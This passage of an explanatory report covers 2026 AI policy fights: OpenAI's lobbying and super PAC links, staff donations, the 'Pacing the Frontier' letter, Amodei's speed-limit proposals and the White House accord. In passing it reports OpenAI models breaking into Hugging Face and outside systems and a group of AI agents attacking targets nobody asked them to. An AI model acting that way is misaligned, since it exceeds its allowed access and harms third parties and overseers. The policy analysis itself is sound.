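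In spring 2026 OpenAI employees complained to Lehane's team about some of the company's policy positions and its links to Leading the Future. They were also disappointed over the Illinois safe harbour during this period. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC. One unnamed employee gave this account to Transformer.

On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said that it had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate, and that Brockman's donations were personal. It also said that it did not control Leading the Future and could not see how the group was run, and that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. It criticised astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement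 and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that staff could now show the statement to congressional aides.

The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose Vlasto to co-lead it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had written in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that the "corporate funders all have a say" and that they dealt directly with Leading the Future's two heads.

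Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that the Brockmans had not given to Build American AI either, and that Lehane was consulted at the start but is no longer involved. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, whose money appears in the super PAC's public filings. Those filings do not show who funds Build American AI, which can keep its donors secret. OpenAI's denial that it donated may well be true, but a reader of the June statement would not have guessed that its chief lobbyist had helped create the group.

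A few days after the statement, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X, the kind of tactic OpenAI had just criticised.

### Where the employees' money went

Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a group founded partly to counter the network that Brockman supports. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that, and another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores. He told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

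Employees also gave directly to candidates. The law limits such gifts to $3,500 per election, but a campaign can spend the money as it likes, whereas a super PAC has to buy its own advertisements without consulting the candidate. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI employees had given campaigns more than $300,000 and Anthropic employees more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI worked on safety.

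The table combines Fearn's figures with a comparison by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, of federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was running for Congress in San Francisco.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company | None to super PACs or candidates, by its own account | $20 million to Public First Action |
| Senior executives | Greg Brockman and his wife: $25 million to Leading the Future; Sam Altman: $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner | Dario Amodei: $1 million to Public First, a super PAC tied to Public First Action |
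| Employees, to super PACs | Over $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance (7 people); $200,000 to Dream NYC (1 person) | $2.2 million to Public First (5 people); $790,000 to Dream NYC (1 person) |
| Employees, directly to Bores | $86,000 (16 people) | $254,000 (45 people) |
| Employees, directly to Wiener | $93,000 (17 people) | About $200,000 (34 people) |

Anthropic's employees gave to the same side as their chief executive and their company, so their donations were not dissent. The OpenAI employees who donated opposed their president. They gave roughly $635,000 in total, of which about $220,000 went to Bores, Wiener and a third candidate, Manny Rutinel, and the rest to the two super PACs. The Brockmans gave Leading the Future about 40 times as much. Cerón Uribe gave two-thirds of the employees' total, so the total is weak evidence of how many colleagues agreed with him.

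Donating has some advantages over signing a petition, because a researcher can oppose a company's political allies without disclosing secrets, resigning or persuading management. But public records show the donor's name and employer, which may deter people who fear for their careers. Sneha Revanur, president of the advocacy group Encode, took the gifts as a sign that OpenAI's employees felt able to oppose their leaders openly. The June statement gave them some protection, because OpenAI defended Brockman's donations by saying all its employees were free to take part in politics.

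### Why OpenAI changed its position

Staff had expressed disappointment about SB 3444 before OpenAI dropped it, so they may have influenced the decision, but the public evidence for this is thin. There is no published letter and no count of the objectors, and the meeting with Lehane may have taken place after OpenAI endorsed SB 315. The employees' known demands at the meeting concerned the super PAC.

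OpenAI also had much less to lose by abandoning the safe harbour in May than in March. The bill's sponsor had said the liability relief was unlikely to survive, Anthropic was lobbying against it, and legal scholars had attacked it in the press. At least seven families had sued AI companies after their children's suicides, as Wisor told senators at the April hearing. The safe harbour covered only disasters with many victims or enormous damage, so it would not have affected those cases. But OpenAI was defending some of the lawsuits, which made it an awkward advocate for limiting liability.

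OpenAI describes its new position as a strategy to get a national standard. Lehane told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were always going to regulate AI, and that the open question was "what kind" of rules. If large states copy one another, they can create a national standard without Congress, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism". He modelled it on the industry's success in getting similar privacy laws through many state legislatures. Privacy advocates disliked many of those laws, partly because they did not let people sue. The strategy explains the endorsement of SB 315 reasonably well, but not why OpenAI had supported SB 3444 only a month earlier, since neither California nor New York had given developers such a safe harbour.

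Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had good reason to be suspicious of OpenAI, because it had subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. He had expected the company to ask Illinois to leave out the audits. He told Politico that OpenAI's earlier state lobbying looked "extremely reactive and haphazard" and that Illinois looked more like "a deliberate reset". Praise from a frequent opponent is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's policy had changed. Still, the audits will not burden OpenAI much, because they start in 2028, measure the company against a framework it writes itself, and apply equally to its large competitors.

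Leading the Future softened its position at about the same time. It endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the Act's sponsor, and Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it passed. OpenAI may influence the super PAC more than it admits. Or both may have been responding to the failure of preemption and to growing public concern about AI, in which case OpenAI would probably have changed its position without its employees' complaints. Andreessen Horowitz did not soften its position, and a group it backs opposed both laws.

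Employees probably had more effect on the June statement than on the Illinois bill. They had asked OpenAI to clarify its relationship with Leading the Future, and the company did so shortly after the meeting, although no law required it to. Reporters were also asking Lehane about the super PAC, so employees were not the only source of pressure. OpenAI gave up little by making the statement, which did not commit Brockman to stop donating.

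OpenAI still wants preemption. In the agenda it published on 3 June, it supports the three state laws but also asks Congress to override state rules on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane warned against "policy creep" in the states and argued that they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. He also listed independent audits among the duties that a federal law should impose. By September the company was hiring more state lobbyists, including a former Meta policy manager with Republican experience to cover the Southeast (Axios, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, 2026). If Congress writes a federal law, OpenAI will have to decide how hard to defend the audit requirement, which it has a better chance of getting removed in Congress than it had in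 Illinois.

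## The call to slow AI development in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help create the means to slow AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a plan for doing so, and the heads of several rivals backed it. The White House answered with a voluntary accord that carries no penalties. By the end of November Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei was asking Congress for a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

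### The July letter

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that appeared on 28 July, asked only that the government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. "Automated" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human direction. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signers saw "a real risk" that capabilities would grow faster than people could understand or control them.

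Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read the letter as a request to prepare for future coordination. The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The tools would help in the two-firm example, because a company that slows down in return for its rivals' promises needs a way to check that the rivals keep them. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts said the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

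The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, more than 1,200 on the second and 1,293 by Thursday morning, according to Notebookcheck. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. That is a small part of the companies' combined workforce, but many of the signers were unusually senior. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's safety and alignment lead Anca Dragan, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI for the company Safe Superintelligence.

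The letter followed shortly after OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, so their researchers who signed it in 2026 were publicly agreeing with management, which carries little risk. In 2024, by contrast, employees who supported California's SB 1047 were asking for a law that most of their employers opposed. The number of signatures on the 2026 letter is therefore good evidence that people who build these systems are concerned, but not that they disagree with their employers.

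The companies also had a commercial reason to want clearer rules. In the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had restricted some frontier models while explaining little about how it chose them. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. If officials can delay a company's product at short notice, the company may well prefer a formal process, even a fairly strict one.

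### The split at Meta

Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter. The same day, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Days earlier, Meta had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in supporting open-weight models such as its own Llama.

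The two men's positions are not strictly contradictory, since someone can want companies to publish today's models and also want a way to slow development in case future models start to improve themselves. Zhao's signature stands out because he asked Washington to prepare controls on the same day that Zuckerberg warned against them. It had no visible effect on Meta's policy. Zuckerberg signed the White House accord two months later, but so did the heads of companies with very different views, and the accord did not address the pace of development.

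### Amodei's September plan

Amodei had asked for stronger regulation before the staff letter. In June he called for mandatory tests of advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also conceded that measures Anthropic had supported until then, including transparency laws, were "not enough" (Amodei). SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed nine months earlier, is a transparency law.

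In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was OpenAI's security incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has an obvious interest in the subject, and he presented this forecast only as a worry.

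Campaigners had called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thought it had made little sense then because nobody could say how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not coherently deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could not learn much from them about those dangers. Current models can do both, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

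His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
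3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying it.

The second step needs governments partly because of antitrust law. Lawfare treated a coordinated pause as the hardest case for antitrust law. It quoted one market-leading developer's statement that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did too.

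According to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all supported the plan within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Altman's support was not a complete surprise, because the day after the July letter he had said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Supporting the plan committed these executives to very little, because its only immediate obligation was the one Anthropic had placed on itself, and a chief executive who backs coordination in principle can still reject any particular set of terms.

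### The White House accord and the blocked bill

President Trump had no wish to slow the industry. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

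1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
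4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord's text allows that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law eventually. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Less than three months earlier, Illinois had made outside audits compulsory from 2028, so for the largest developers the third layer mostly anticipated a legal requirement.

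None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators, but this overstates the similarity. An auditor who assesses a company's controls might visit once a year and see what the company prepares, whereas an embedded evaluator would be in the building while staff decided whether to start a training run.

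The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

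On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for preemption in 2025, objected (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Because one objection is enough to block a bill under that procedure, the episode does not show how many senators would have voted for it. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that separate talks between the parties had already stalled. The accord therefore did not cause the deadlock, though it gave opponents of legislation something to cite against it.

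### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release some of the models they had built. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast.

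Two dozen sources is a large number for a story of this kind, and it would be hard for one aggrieved person to have invented it. But the sources were anonymous, and Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) reproduces a passage that calls them "familiar with the internal debates", which can include people who do not work at either company. "Many employees" could mean fifty or a thousand. An anonymous staff survey would show how many employees share the fear, but, as with the whistleblowing channels, no company has published one.

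The companies' actions lend the Axios report some support. OpenAI had stopped the rollout of a new model in late September because of safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". By 30 November Anthropic had suspended the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that block misuse. But management was more hopeful than the staff Axios described. Anthropic planned to resume releases once the classifiers improved, while some employees apparently doubted that better safeguards would ever be enough. Six days after the article, Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

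Withholding a dangerous model from customers also does not address the danger that the July letter described. A company can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Most of the public's protection against a bad product, such as reviews, lawsuits and competitors' tests, starts only when the company sells it. SB 53 normally requires summaries of internal risks only every three months, which is a long time if models are improving one another.

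### Five principles for a federal law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, put much more emphasis on what happens inside a company before release. It proposed a federal law with five elements for developers at or near the frontier. The first would require a developer to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block a release or even a training run. The power to block releases resembles the one that California dropped after the veto of SB 1047.

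The third element would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The fourth, which Amodei calls a speed limit, would require a developer that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve the next one. He suggested 60 to 90 days. The fifth would bar a developer from training or deploying a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match. This rule resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February, except that a legislature would impose it on every frontier developer.

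The speed limit is the newest of the five. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each model helps its developer build the next in half the time, so that five successive models take 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5 days, or 155 days in total. If the developer waited 14 days before each one and made no progress meanwhile, the five would take 225 days. With a 60-day wait, they would take 455. The rule would slow development modestly while each model takes several months, but much more in the runaway case that Amodei fears, because a 60-day rule would keep models at least 60 days apart however fast the machines worked.

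The true delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep using the older model while they waited. At least under the version of the rule that Anthropic has adopted, they could also use the new model for safety research. The boundary between safety research and other research is not always clear. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but it may also make the model a better research assistant.

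Regulators would also need to decide when a model was "significantly" more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei credited OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A single number is harder to dispute than a broad judgement of capability, but a model can become much better at a task such as research without becoming much better at predicting text.

OpenAI put forward its own proposal on 30 November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed it under the heading "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". During the summer, Amodei had suggested a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft, and Hassabis had suggested a federal body to review models before launch.

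### What Anthropic has done and what it only asks for

Amodei's essay also listed steps that Anthropic had taken without a law. The table sets them beside his requests to Congress.

| | What Amodei asks Congress to require | What Anthropic had done by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever training or internal use of a frontier model begins | Regular risk reports under its own policy |
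| Testing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block a model | A pause in general releases, which the company can end when it chooses |
| Embedded evaluators | Compulsory at every frontier developer | Evaluators have begun work at Anthropic |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days | 14 days |
| Matching capability with safety | A ban on training or deploying models that lack adequate protection | Pretraining of the next model postponed from November to January at the earliest |

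The delay to pretraining is the most substantial of these steps. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and all later stages depend on it. Anthropic said no incident had caused the delay. It said it would use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

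*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of capability research, to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had moved earlier. The reassignment may matter more than the delay, because a company that postpones a training run but leaves its best researchers on capability work will soon make up the lost time.

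The 14-day wait looks weaker. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that it is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei answered that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic might lengthen the wait. Like firm A in the two-firm example, a company can ask for a strict rule and follow a milder one without contradicting itself while its rivals follow none. Still, until Congress acts, the public gets a wait of only 14 days. Parekh adds that Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

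Not all competitors had slowed down. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement with a large advance in its Gemini models. Investors were not alarmed by Anthropic's delay. The company's shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, after falling below their offer price the previous week.

### Is it regulatory capture?

In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Critics had similarly described the July letter as an attempt by established companies to keep newcomers out.

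The charge has some merit. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every frontier developer has to wait 60 days, the leading company keeps its lead, and in the autumn of 2026 that company was arguably Anthropic. A challenger would become subject to the law just as it came close enough to threaten the leaders. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic consistently asks for rules that favour it, such as requirements for tests and audits that it already carries out.

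The details of the plan fit the charge less well. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a small model would have no new duties. Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with the states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A firm using regulation to protect itself would more likely have asked for preemption of state laws and a liability safe harbour, which is close to what OpenAI was seeking in the spring. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also restrict Anthropic much more than the 14 days it has chosen.

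Anyone who makes a charge of capture also has to show harm to the public, and Sacks has not shown why a delay of two or three months would cause any. The charge is at least as easy to make against the accord that Sacks praised, in which six companies and the president agreed that the companies would supervise themselves.

### China and open models

After the July letter, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The question is especially serious for Amodei, who thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If the lead is six months and a legal wait delays each American model by the full two or three months, American companies would lose it after two or three models, provided that Chinese developers kept up their pace.

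Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means. According to Mowshowitz, he supports three bills on the subject and argues that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Chinese developers depend heavily on advanced chips, so export controls could offset at least part of the delay, but nobody can say in advance that they would offset all of it. The July signers had conceded that no company or country would slow down unilaterally, so they asked for an international effort. The American and Chinese governments took a small first step in September, when they agreed on a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump did not sound eager to go further. "Because we're leading," he said. "Why would I want to do anything?"

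AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules, even though the aim is an international agreement. This would let the United States learn how to verify limits on its own companies before negotiating over anyone else's. The country would also have to accept the risk that Catalini described for as long as the negotiations take.

The effect on open-weight models divides the industry more sharply. Anthropic had already had to say, in a statement Willison quotes, that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei's plan does not include such a ban, and most open-weight developers are too far behind the frontier for the plan's rules to apply to them. But one that reached the frontier would find several of the rules very hard to meet. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can sell access to customers without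 using the model for research during the waiting period, but once a developer publishes the weights, anybody can immediately use them to improve another model. To comply with the spirit of the rule, the developer would have to hold back the release. The fifth principle raises the same difficulty with altered copies that Meta complained about in 2024.

Supporters of the plan could reply that a safety rule should do this, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its developer gives it away. But the plan would burden Meta more than Anthropic if Meta kept publishing its best models, and Zuckerberg could object to that even if he cares about safety.

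### Should companies in the race set the pace?

"It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, when Amodei signed the July letter. Karpf made a similar complaint in September. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. The company's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". (Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could make confident decisions about safety. It was reportedly still looking for at least $30 billion from private investors.)

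The companies reply, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor. But the six-week delay shows that a company has some room to slow down alone before that argument applies. Sinofsky's remark also omits that the signers wanted a limit on their competitors as well as themselves, which only a government can impose.

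Karpf has a better point about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, and Karpf argues that evaluators without it are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, many will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and are unlikely to write reports that would hurt their chances. If they earn the same, someone has to fund their salaries, and much of the money in AI safety comes from people invested in the companies.

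METR's critical reviews of Anthropic suggest that outsiders can still be useful under these conditions. In November METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which gave the company's critics a striking figure. But Anthropic granted METR's access and could withdraw it. In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress to require embedded evaluators everywhere, which would address part of the problem. A law would also need to specify who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether they can publish without the company's consent. Otherwise it could give legal force to the arrangement Karpf describes.

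Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy itself. Anthropic says it must stay near the front so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but in his view this also gives those companies a reason to hurry. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for what it is building, and that a race to copy them is not worth having if it comes with a race to superintelligence.

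### Whether staff led their executives

The July letter was the largest joint statement by AI employees, and Amodei took its title for his essays, but the dates do not really support the conclusion that employees persuaded the executives. Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, and Anthropic had asked that month for a verifiable way to pause. The two reasons he gave in September were faster progress and the security incident, both of which employees could see for themselves. The heads of research at OpenAI and Meta were among the first to sign the letter, so it was partly a statement by executives from the start.

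Both groups were probably responding to the same events, but the letter addressed a concern that no executive could have settled alone. A chief executive who proposes a slowdown may suspect that his own researchers will resent it or leave, and that his rivals' researchers will ignore it. After July, each company knew that more than a thousand of these researchers, including several of its competitors' most senior scientists, wanted the option of slowing down. This must have made it easier for Altman and Musk to agree in September, although nobody has produced evidence that it changed either man's mind.

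Some employees wanted more than their leaders did. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The letter was only a request for the tools to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. More than a thousand people from rival companies signed the letter, which is probably why its requests were more modest than the most worried signers wanted.

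Axios's November article about staff fears probably did not cause Anthropic's delay either. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining that month, and a company does not normally rearrange a project of that size in six days. The fears themselves may have contributed, since they were circulating inside the company before reporters heard of them.

Staff also influence companies through the jobs they turn down, according to Amodei. He asks each person who joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they rejected. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This combines what Hirschman called exit and voice, since candidates reject a company and tell it why. However, Amodei is describing his own success as a recruiter, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whichever practice they think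 Anthropic would like to hear about.

On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' safety warnings months before the company's models began to break into outside systems. If the report is right, the warnings achieved little by themselves, and OpenAI's leaders started to talk publicly about slowing down only after the models had done some of what employees had feared.
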